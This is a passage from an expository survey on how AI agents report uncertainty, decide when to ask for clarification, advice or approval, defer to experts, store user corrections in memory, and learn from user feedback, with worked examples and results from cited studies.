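Two methods from 2025 don't use the reader's forecast. Damani and colleagues' Brier reward scores the number the model states, and the *MetaFaith* instructions are meant to match the model's wording to its own confidence. Both are simpler to apply than Band and colleagues' method, but neither rewards the model for the belief a reader ends up with. With Band and colleagues' method, though, words chosen for one reader may mislead another, so a number is safer in a report that goes to a whole board.

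### What the agent should tell the manager

The manager most needs to know why the agent is unsure and how to resolve the doubt, and a percentage alone includes neither. If the agent writes "I am 70% confident in this report," the manager might spend an hour checking sums when the doubt is about which quarters to use. A manager who meant fiscal quarters will see the mistake at once if the agent instead writes "You didn't say which quarters you meant, so I used calendar quarters." The agent can add "Reply 'fiscal' and I'll redo the totals" so the manager can correct it with a one-word reply.

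Long and Chilton recommend something similar for an agent that books flights. When it confirms a flight, the agent should also say that the flight arrives 30 minutes later than the traveler asked and offer to find an earlier one. Their position paper includes no experiment, but other evidence supports the idea. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made an answer easy to check relative to the task. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could tell that some answers were doubtful but couldn't correct them, so a specific remedy might have helped.

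The percentage is still useful. An agent can name only the gaps it has noticed, while a confidence estimate based on its past results can also reflect mistakes it doesn't know about. A manager with 40 reports to review and time to check only five can use the percentages to rank them. For a forecast, such as whether a customer will renew in December, the probability may be the main thing the agent can offer.

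For the quarterly report, the agent could write: "You didn't say which quarters you meant, so I used calendar quarters. I'm about 70% sure that's right. If you meant fiscal quarters, reply 'fiscal' and I'll redo the totals." The message should probably be no longer than that, given how people respond to longer explanations.

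## Asking for advice, help or permission

A sales agent preparing a quarterly report finds that the shared drive is nearly full and asks a manager, "Should I delete the old files?" This question could be any of four requests, depending on what the agent lacks.

| What the agent lacks | Kind of request | Who can supply it | A clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manager meant by "tidy up the drive" | Clarifying question | The manager | "Did you want files deleted, or only sorted?" |
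| Whether any program still uses the files | Advice request | The IT department | "Does anything still read the 2023 folder?" |
| Authority to delete files it has already picked | Approval request | The owner of the files | "I plan to delete these 212 files. May I?" |
| The competence to choose | Deferral | Someone who can judge | "Here is the list. Please decide which ones go." |

A plain "yes" is risky because the manager may be answering a different question from the one the agent meant. The manager may only be confirming what "tidy up" meant, without knowing that the payroll program reads three of the files. An IT technician can say whether any program needs the files, but can't give permission to destroy another department's records.

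Some requests belong to two kinds at once. A robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave, when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, may ask which bowl the person means. The answer clarifies what the person wants and may also prevent a fire. Most research on robots counts all such requests as "help". That category is enough for measuring whether a task succeeds, but an office agent also has to work out whom to ask.

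### When to hand over a decision

Deferral has the simplest rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider a program that sorts cases into categories and can pass any case to an expert. If a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it, the program should hand over a case when

P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

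Suppose the sales agent has to classify an incoming payment and assigns a probability of 0.55 to a sale, 0.30 to a deposit and 0.15 to a supplier's refund. A bookkeeper gets payments like this right 80% of the time, so handing it over raises the chance of a correct entry from 0.55 to 0.80. If the bookkeeper were right only half the time, the agent should classify the payment itself. An older approach applies the same penalty to every case handed over, so the decision depends only on the model's confidence and ignores the bookkeeper's accuracy.

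Mozannar and Sontag's rule can also account for the bookkeeper's time by including a penalty c for each request. The agent then defers only if the expert's chance of being right, minus c, is at least as high as its own. If an interruption is a tenth as bad as a wrong entry, the agent should hand over only payments it is at most 70% sure about. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general penalty, α × (expert's error) + β, which lets an expert's mistake count for more or less than the agent's.

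To learn the rule, the program needs a record of the expert's past decisions and the correct answers. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of categories and train the network to minimize

−log p(correct category) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer).

With ideal training, the network's outputs are proportional to the probabilities being compared. For the payment, these are 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.80. Dividing each by their sum, 1.80, gives 0.31, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, 0.44, so the agent hands the payment over. The expert may also have information that the program doesn't. For example, the bookkeeper may phone the customer. The program has no access to the call, but it can learn from the record that the bookkeeper does well on such payments.

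Training the classifier and the deferral rule together helps. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a classifier that can draw only one straight boundary. When trained alone, the classifier is fitted to both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. When trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialize in the smaller one. A firm that buys a finished model gets less of this benefit because it can train only the part that decides when to defer.

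As in the off-switch game, an overconfident agent defers too rarely. If it thinks it has an 85% chance of being right when the real chance is 55%, it will keep the payment.

### Asking the way through a house

When an agent asks for advice, it still does the work itself. Nguyen has studied navigation agents that do this since 2019. In earlier methods, the helper usually had to name the learner's exact next action. In Nguyen's first systems, the helper could instead give a subgoal, an intermediate place to reach, but the agent could only make a general call for help. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, let the agent choose between three requests:

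- a description of its current location ("You are in the living room, next to a couch");
- a fuller description of the goal ("The cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink");
- a subgoal, roughly halfway to the goal ("Find the statue in the hallway").

The agent worked in simulated houses, where a simulated person asked it to find, say, a mug in a kitchen. It succeeded only if it stopped at the exact place the person had in mind. It first learned to navigate using detailed descriptions of its surroundings. The researchers then removed the current room's name from these descriptions and kept only the 100 most common of about 1,000 kinds of object, to imitate a robot that sees less well in a real home.

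From then on, the agent's navigation policy stayed fixed, and a second policy learned through reinforcement learning when to ask and what to ask for. The penalty was 0.01 for every request or move, and the remaining distance to the goal for stopping, so a request was worthwhile only if the answer tended to shorten the route or bring the agent closer to the goal. The researchers deliberately didn't train the second policy on human questions, because people rarely need to ask what objects are next to them, but a robot with poor vision might.

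The table gives success rates in percent.

| Help the agent received | Known house, new starting room | Known house, new kind of object | Unseen house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Full description of the goal | 67.2 | 56.6 | 9.7 |
| Full descriptions of the goal and of every location | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
| As many requests as the learned policy, mostly at random times | 78.8 | 68.5 | 12.7 |
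| Requests chosen by the learned policy | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| Learned requests, with an agent that always reaches its subgoals | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

In unseen houses, asking raised the agent's success rate from 3.0% to 19.8%, though it still failed most tasks. Asking at the right moments accounted for about seven percentage points of the gain. The learned policy asked about the goal once, at the start, and asked for most of its subgoals in the middle of the task. It averaged about five requests and 11 moves.

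The last row suggests that the agent's main problem was following the advice, since an agent that could always reach its subgoals succeeded 92.6% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues let the agent ask for smaller steps, as subgoals of subgoals, success in unseen houses rose from 21.6% to 33.5% in validation tests. Subgoal requests also rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per task, which would be a lot of interruptions for a real person. The simulated helper was always available and knew the best route.

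### KnowNo and conformal prediction

An agent that learns to ask by trial and error comes with no promise about how often it will fail. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, wanted users to be able to set the failure rate in advance. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
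2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is correct. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that step.
3. The program discards every option below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. Suppose researchers have marked the correct step in 99 example scenes, and the user accepts a 10% failure rate. For each scene, the researchers calculate a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

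For a new instruction, the model might give its four options confidences of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and the fifth option 0. Two options remain, so the robot asks. If the confidences were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, only one would remain and the robot would act.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest score. When it is, the correct step is among the options the robot keeps, and either the robot carries it out or the person picks it.

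This works even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, but the robot then asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks, a robot using GPT-3.5, which favored some answer letters over others, would have asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L. Both planned correctly in 87% of cases.

Errors compound over a long task, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences instead of single steps. They score each example by the model's lowest confidence across the correct steps, so the threshold covers the entire task.

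The guarantee covers only the plan, and a robot can fail in other ways. In kitchen tests with a real robot and a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo assumes that the description includes all the relevant objects and that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. The guarantee no longer holds if the camera system misses the metal bowl or the gripper drops it.

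A change of surroundings does too, because the argument about ranks holds only if new scenes resemble the examples. Even in familiar surroundings, the guarantee holds only on average. If 80% of instructions are easy and the robot always gets them right, it can fail on half of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. A user who mostly gives hard instructions would see far more failures than expected.

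KnowNo also often needs help. When a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, it needed help in 92% of trials and succeeded in 74%, against a target of 75%. A simpler method that reached the same planning accuracy needed help in every trial.

### Fewer questions and whole-task guarantees

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes some unnecessary questions to conformal prediction. When the confidence scores are poor, the method can keep its guarantee only by leaving too many options in the set. The paper proposes that the model first list what the person might mean, such as the left or right hole for a block, and give each meaning a probability. The robot can then distinguish an ambiguous instruction from a task it cannot do, and it asks less often.

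Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements without a written list of options. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a detector to track such a model's token-level uncertainty over time and signal when the robot should ask for help. The detector was most reliable when trained with detailed labels. The paper uses conformal prediction mainly as a baseline and argues that robots acting over many steps need their own methods.

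Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) instead calibrate on whether the robot completes the whole task, which includes the movement failures that KnowNo leaves out. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far each planned movement is from what an expert would do. If the predicted distance is above a threshold, the expert takes over for that step. To choose the threshold, they run the robot on a set of test tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. They accept a value only if a robot that failed at the highest rate the user allows would be very unlikely to fail so few times.

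Suppose researchers test 20 candidate thresholds on 100 tasks, set a 10% limit on failures, and accept a 10% risk of approving any bad threshold. Each candidate then has to pass at a significance level of 0.10/20 = 0.005. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing two or fewer failures would be 0.002, and the chance of three or fewer would be 0.008, so a candidate passes with at most two failures. Among the candidates that pass, the researchers pick the one with which the agent asked least often.

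In simulated tasks, R2-VLA had an average success rate 9 to 11 percentage points higher than a similar system that never asked for help. Some gain is expected when an expert takes over difficult steps. The test in this example would also take 2,000 runs with an expert on call, which is much easier to arrange in a simulator than in a kitchen.

### When one mistake is final

A 10% failure rate is acceptable for sorting toy food but not for surgery. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that nobody can repair, which they call catastrophes. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, so the agent's chance of getting through all the steps is

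μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

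Even with this assumption, in some problems the agent must either ask constantly or face almost certain catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 90% of the sections never get an answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

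The agent could avoid failure by asking once in each section, on only 1% of the steps. But any agent whose share of steps spent asking shrinks toward zero will fail on some problem with enough sections. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that ordinary work is like this.

The rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations that the rules in the class can answer in every possible combination. Rules of the form "approve payments below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a large payment and rejects a smaller one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. If the class meets a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, the situations can come in any order.

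Under these conditions, the agent keeps a weighted set of candidate rules, asks the mentor at random moments to find out which rules match the mentor's behavior, and usually follows a rule that has done well. It also asks when it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the remaining mistakes close to known situations, where they carry little risk.

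However, the asking rate may fall very slowly. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the rate after T steps is proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is 0.10 for n = 1 but 0.72 for n = 10. An office agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem guarantees little reduction in requests to its mentor within any realistic period.

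*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also do useful work in a world where actions can permanently change what is possible. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has only one attempt, so it can't learn which is which by experimenting, but a mentor can show it.

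Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows their own path. Some earlier theories compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck where no action can improve its reward counts as performing perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its rate of asking for help goes to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets.

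The proof assumes the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is. The paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The agent also starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor, so giving it data beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that considers many possible worlds and returns control to a trusted mentor when pursuing its goal looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's own pursuit of reward won't trigger any event that has a simple description until a mentor has triggered it. If a mentor deletes a shared folder even once, the guarantee could therefore stop covering that event. The paper does not give a version that a computer could run, leaving that to future work.

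### Helpers who are wrong, tired or absent

Mozannar and Sontag's rule accounts for the expert's mistakes, whereas KnowNo assumes that people choose correctly when the robot asks. If a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 90% asks for help in 67% of tasks and people choose the wrong option in a tenth of those, its success rate could fall to about 83%. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, which is a weak guarantee if the mentor is careless. They suggest that without a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent.

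Nguyen and colleagues tested an uncooperative helper, which ignored the agent's request and supplied one of the three kinds of information at random. Success in unseen houses fell only from 19.8% to 16.1%. But every reply was true, so the test provides little evidence about false advice. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests false alarms, or warnings about steps that were safe. The paper acknowledges that real feedback is also delayed and sparse. For a person giving permission, missing a real danger is usually a more serious error than raising a false alarm.

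In theory, ideal deferral can't do worse than the better of the two partners, because each case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. But Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. The experiments covered many ways of working together, so the analysis doesn't test deferral directly. An agent also needs to know how reliable its helper is, but only 10 of the 50 works in their review modeled uncertainty about the person.

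Routine approval is a different problem, because a "yes" from someone who hasn't read the request contains no information. Take the merger of customer records from the off-switch example, which is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose the manager reads a share r of requests properly, judges those correctly, and approves the rest unread. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 2 + 4r,

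compared with 2 for acting at once. A manager who reads everything adds 4, while one who reads a tenth adds only 0.4. If each interruption does 0.5 worth of harm, the second manager's approvals are worse than having no approval step.

Asking too often could cause this. Suppose the manager can read ten requests a day carefully, and the agent sends 40, of which ten are dangerous. If the manager reads ten at random, they catch 2.5 dangerous ones on average. If the agent sent only the dangerous ones, they would catch all ten. These numbers are invented, and neither the robot experiments nor the theory measures how quickly people's attention fades. Experienced Claude Code users skip step-by-step approval more often but also interrupt more, so they may have shifted their attention rather than lost it. A firm could measure r in its own office by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that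 people ought to refuse.

There may also be nobody available to ask. If 1,000 agents each make ten requests a day and each answer takes two minutes, answering them takes 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, which is always safe in the paper's model. The agent learns by acting only where a mistake can't be catastrophic. This fails if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe place to start. In practice, declining isn't always safe, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a customer database.

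An agent can make it easier for someone to give informed approval by first checking what it can, then including in its request anything that might change the person's answer. An agent clearing a full drive could write: "I'd like to delete 209 files from 2023. I've kept three that payroll still uses. Nobody can restore the files afterwards. May I go ahead?"

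## Adapting to a user through context and memory

An agent has to store the answer to a question it asks, or it will ask again next time. It can do this without changing the model. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) write a system's response as f(θ, M, q), where θ is the model's parameters, M is whatever the system has stored outside them, and q is the request. Developers can adapt the system's behavior to each user by changing M while keeping θ the same for everyone.

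### From a correction to a stored note

If a sales manager tells an agent halfway through a task to use fiscal quarters, the agent applies the correction at once but keeps it only for that conversation. It can lose the correction sooner if the session outgrows the context window. A coding agent such as Claude Code then replaces the history with a summary, and according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), the summary can leave out a detail the user still needs.

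An instruction file lasts longer because the program copies the user's standing rules from it into the context at the start of every session. Claude Code also rereads its main instruction file after summarizing the conversation, so a rule in that file stays in the context even if the summary leaves it out.

With stored memories, the system does the writing, usually in three steps:

1. **Writing.** A language model picks out what seems worth keeping, such as "The manager wants fiscal quarters in sales reports." In Mem0, one of the systems in *MemoryBench*, the model compares each new note with the old ones and decides whether to add it, update or delete an existing note, or do nothing.
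2. **Retrieval.** When a new request arrives, a search program ranks the notes by how well they match it. Some programs count shared words. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Insertion.** The program pastes the best matches into the prompt, next to the request. Most of the systems in *MemoryBench* used five.

The model then answers as it would any other prompt. If the manager asks in February for "the Q4 numbers for the board", a word search may miss a note about sales reports, in which case the model will respond as though nobody had corrected it.

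### How far a correction reaches

Suppose the manager says "fiscal quarters, please" about a report for one client. The correction might apply to this report only, to all of this client's reports, or to every report. The manager didn't say which, so the agent has to choose a scope when it saves the note.

The two possible errors do different amounts of harm. A note that is too narrow makes the agent ask again, which is annoying but visible. One that is too broad makes it produce wrong reports without asking. In an invented example, the manager will order four reports for this client and eight other reports next year. A question counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong report as 10. The agent asks whenever its note doesn't cover a report. It assigns a 5% probability that the correction was meant only for this report, 65% that it was meant for all of this client's reports and 30% that it was meant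 for every report.

| Scope of the saved note | Cost if meant for this report | Cost if meant for this client | Cost if meant for every report | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This report | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| This client | 48 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Every report | 120 | 80 | 0 | 58 |

The middle scope is the best guess, but asking "Just for this client, or for all your reports?" would carry a penalty of 1 and settle all twelve.

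Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split a message into separate points and sort each by its relation to the original task. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid response to the task must satisfy it, a "Spec" if it only selects among valid responses, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for the task. Only a Fix should become default behavior. In their example, a factual correction is a Fix, a request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null.

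On this test, "fiscal quarters" is a Spec, because a report by calendar quarter would also have been a valid response to the manager's first request. The test is useful for ruling out applying the preference to everyone, but it doesn't determine whether the preference belongs to the client or the manager, which is usually the hard part for an office agent.

Saving the reason along with the rule helps, as *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* recommends for software decisions. "Use fiscal quarters, because this client's contract sets targets by fiscal year" gives the agent a reason not to apply the rule to other clients, and to drop it if the contract changes.

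### Memories in Claude Code and ChatGPT

Claude Code keeps the user's instructions apart from its own notes. The table follows Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

| | Instruction files (CLAUDE.md) | Auto memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The user | Claude |
| Contents | Instructions and rules | Patterns and preferences it has picked up, partly from corrections |
| Scope | A project, a user or an organization | One working copy of a project |
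| What enters each session | The file | The first 200 lines or 25 KB |

Users can also limit a rule to certain file types, which deals with part of the scope problem by hand. According to BestHub's *Understanding Claude Code's Project Memory*, the /memory command lists the loaded files and lets the user edit them or turn off auto memory.

Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as context, "not enforced configuration". A note that reads "never delete customer files" makes deletion less likely but can't prevent it. The documentation recommends preventing it with a hook, a separate program that blocks the action whatever the model decides.

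OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes two memory settings in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. With "Reference chat history" on, ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations, but it doesn't retain every detail, so OpenAI advises users to save anything it should always remember.

Deleting a fact from ChatGPT's memory takes more work than saving one. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The summary that users can read may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on, according to AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory*, a vendor's guide checked against OpenAI's help pages in September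 2026.

The controls have also changed. Temporary chats did not use memory when OpenAI introduced the feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. By September 2026, according to AI Toolbox, they could use existing memories unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" first.

### Whether stored feedback improves later work

Ai and colleagues tested whether memory systems improve when users comment on their work. They took 11 public datasets, covering legal, academic and general tasks in English and Chinese, and set aside a fifth of the tasks for testing. For the rest, Qwen3-32B simulated a user who discussed the answers for up to three turns. Each system stored these conversations and then attempted the test tasks. All the systems used the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

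The table gives average scores, rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest results on each dataset. The two search methods store whole conversations and look up similar ones. The last three are purpose-built memory systems.

| System | General | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.652 | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| Word search | 0.650 | 0.711 | 0.478 |
| Embedding search | 0.658 | 0.719 | 0.481 |
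| A-Mem | 0.624 | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| Mem0 | too slow to finish | 0.697 | 0.445 |
| MemoryOS | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.429 |

The paper states that systems with memory mostly outperformed the model alone, but its figures don't support this. They cover seven memory methods and also group the tasks by input and output length, and memory came out ahead in only 12 of 47 comparisons. Memory helped more often with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, coming out ahead in 11 of 20 comparisons by domain, against 6 of 20 with the small model.

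Bad feedback might explain these results, so Ai and colleagues checked whether the comments were useful by leaving each conversation in the context and having the model answer the same question again. On one set of creative writing tasks, the average score rose from 5.35 to 6.74 out of 10, though I would not rely on the size of that gain.

The simulated user had access to the grading criteria. The same model without memory averaged 6.69 on the test tasks from that set, so the starting score of 5.35 looks unusually low.

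In a further test, the systems answered the training questions again, with the stored conversations about those questions available for retrieval. Even then, no system beat the model alone by more than about 0.01 in any domain. Ai and colleagues suggest that existing systems treat feedback as facts to look up rather than as guidance on how to do a task. They also warn that irrelevant memories in the prompt make answers worse.

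The purpose-built systems were also slow. MemoryOS took 15 to 21 seconds to store each case, while the search methods took well under a second. On one large set of conversations, Mem0 slowed to more than 20 minutes per entry, and the researchers stopped it after 12 hours.

*MemoryBench* mostly measures whether comments on one task help with a different one. That is harder than remembering a simple preference, such as a manager's use of fiscal quarters, so the results don't show that models forget such preferences. The models tested are also small, and the larger one did better.

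### A few thousand numbers for each user

Some preferences are hard to put into a note. A manager may like a certain kind of headline without being able to describe it. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAP-PER, which stores such preferences as numbers and leaves the main model unchanged.

TAP-PER uses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that converts each token of its input into a list of 4,096 numbers. It puts eight extra lists, which don't correspond to any words, in front of the user's request. Training adjusts these lists to bring the model's output closer to what that user would have written or chosen. Each user therefore has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers of their own, about 130 times fewer than in OPPU, an earlier method that trains a separate add-on for each user.

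To these numbers TAP-PER adds a second set, which it computes afresh for every request from the user's past records. A record's relevance score s falls with its age Δt and with the number of places Δπ that separate it from the request in the user's history:

s − λₜ log(1 + Δt) − λₒ log(1 + Δπ).

The system exponentiates these scores to get weights, so age multiplies a record's weight by (1 + Δt)^(−λₜ). If λₜ were 0.5 and time were measured in days, a 99-day-old record would get a tenth of the weight of an equally relevant one from today. The system learns both λ values during training.

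The table shows three of the six tasks. Movie tagging is scored by accuracy, and the other two by how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Method | Movie tags | News headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.595 | 0.202 | 0.512 |
| Past records pasted into the prompt (best setting) | 0.598 | 0.202 | 0.516 |
| OPPU (best version) | 0.679 | 0.207 | 0.510 |
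| TAP-PER, past records only | 0.657 | 0.212 | 0.507 |
| TAP-PER, complete | 0.751 | 0.219 | 0.538 |

The gain on movie tags is large, but the other two are small, and the one for paper titles was measured on only 107 test questions. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, pasting past records into the prompt produced better titles than TAP-PER.

Cao and colleagues also simulated use over time. They trained on the first half of each user's history, then fed in the rest in five batches, updating only that user's numbers. Paper titles improved steadily, but movie tags improved less, probably because those users averaged 56 records each, compared with 443 for the title writers. Corrupting 30% of the new records lowered the title score only from 0.476 to 0.468. Updates could be unstable with only one or two examples, so this is a poor way to learn "fiscal quarters" from a single remark. The feedback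 consisted of the user's own past titles and tags, not complaints about the model's work.

TAP-PER also relies on shared training, since each user's numbers work only with about 205 million shared parameters that Cao and colleagues trained beforehand. Updating some of these shared parameters too brought the results within about a point of full retraining, but one user's data can then affect everyone.

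### Whether notes are enough

A note is probably the best way to store a preference that fits in a sentence. It takes effect on the next request, the manager can read it, and deleting it restores the old behavior. It should also keep working if the model changes, whereas TAP-PER's numbers work only with the model they were trained with. A user can delete those numbers but can't inspect them to find the one that means "fiscal".

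Per-user training can also go wrong in ways that nobody can inspect. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small add-on every night for one simulated user while keeping the main model frozen. When the model chose what to learn, it improved at first and then got worse.

Even when the right note is retrieved, it may be out of date. If the firm moves to calendar quarters, last year's note will cause errors until someone notices. TAP-PER gives old entries less weight, which helps when tastes change. Without its two age terms, accuracy on movie tags fell from 0.751 to 0.714. But this would be a bad rule for an accounting year, which can stay the same for decades. Two notes can also conflict, for example "use fiscal quarters" and "match the regulator's form", and the model may then follow the wrong one. An agent can limit the damage by mentioning the note it relied on ("Fiscal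 quarters, as you asked in November"), so that the manager can object.

If a developer has trained a model on a saved memory, deleting the memory doesn't remove what the model learned from it. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on.

The most serious limit is that text supplies missing facts more reliably than missing skills. A note can supply the start date of the fiscal year, but if the agent can't reliably combine amounts in three currencies, a note reading "be careful with currencies" probably won't fix that. A worked procedure might, if the model can already follow it.

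### Whether this counts as learning

*MemoryBench* defines continual learning as any change to the parameters θ or the memory M that lowers the expected error on the next request, so an agent that updates only its memory is still learning by that definition. Saving an answer also reduces regret, because the agent doesn't have to ask again. It makes no difference to the manager whether the improvement is stored in θ or M.

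The argument against calling this learning is that the model itself hasn't changed. Without the note, it would make the original mistake again. It also hasn't become better at working out what the next manager means by "quarterly", as a bookkeeper might after a few such corrections.

When a system remembers a fact about a user, it is reasonable to say either that it has learned or that it hasn't. The system has learned the fact, but the model hasn't learned a skill. A developer can test for a skill by giving feedback on some tasks and measuring performance on others. The memory systems in *MemoryBench* seldom do better on this test than a system with no memory.

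## Updating a deployed model's parameters from its users

A developer usually has to change a model's parameters to teach it a skill it can't get from saved notes, and people's reactions during use can supply the training data. Researchers trained simpler agents this way long before anyone tried it on large language models.

### Earlier systems that learned from people

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. People with no technical training could teach the agent Tetris, and it needed fewer games than agents that learned without a teacher.

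People's feedback on an action, however, depends on how the agent has been behaving. A trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt but stop praising the same behavior once it becomes routine. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, therefore treats feedback as a judgment of whether an action is better or worse than what the agent usually does. The researchers used it to teach a physical robot five behaviors.

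Suhr and Artzi trained an agent on feedback from people who gave it written instructions in a cooperative game. The players approved or disapproved of its moves as it carried out the instructions. Over several rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions it followed correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot, in 2022 and collected conversations and ratings from users who agreed to share them. Meta trained a successor on this data, and evaluators preferred it to the original.

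An agent can also decide what to ask the people it learns from. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) describes an agent that spent eight months asking some 236,000 people about photographs on a social network. People might respond to "What type of animal is that?" with sarcasm or not at all, but they were more likely to answer "Is that a dog I see?" with a correction, such as "No, that's a deer." The agent periodically retrained itself on the answers, learning both new visual concepts and which questions people would answer. Its ability to recognize new things in the photographs more than doubled. Because the agent chose whom to approach, users couldn't organize to teach it to be abusive, as they had with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

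### Turning reactions into a training signal

All these systems received feedback that people knew they were giving. Office users seldom stop to rate an answer, so developers also look for implicit feedback, which is evidence of a user's judgment in what the user does next. The same behavior can have more than one explanation:

| What the user does | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
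| Clicks thumbs-down | The answer was wrong | It was right but unwelcome |
| Keeps the agent's edit | The edit was good | Nobody has checked it yet |
| Repeats the request in other words | The agent misunderstood | The user changed their mind |
| Says thanks and leaves | The agent succeeded | The user politely gave up |

Even a simple feedback signal depends on how the developer defines it. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), engineers modified a code editor to record a suggestion as accepted if the programmer pressed Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds passed or the programmer made some other edit. The editor would therefore have recorded a rejection if a programmer spent 11 seconds reading a long suggestion.

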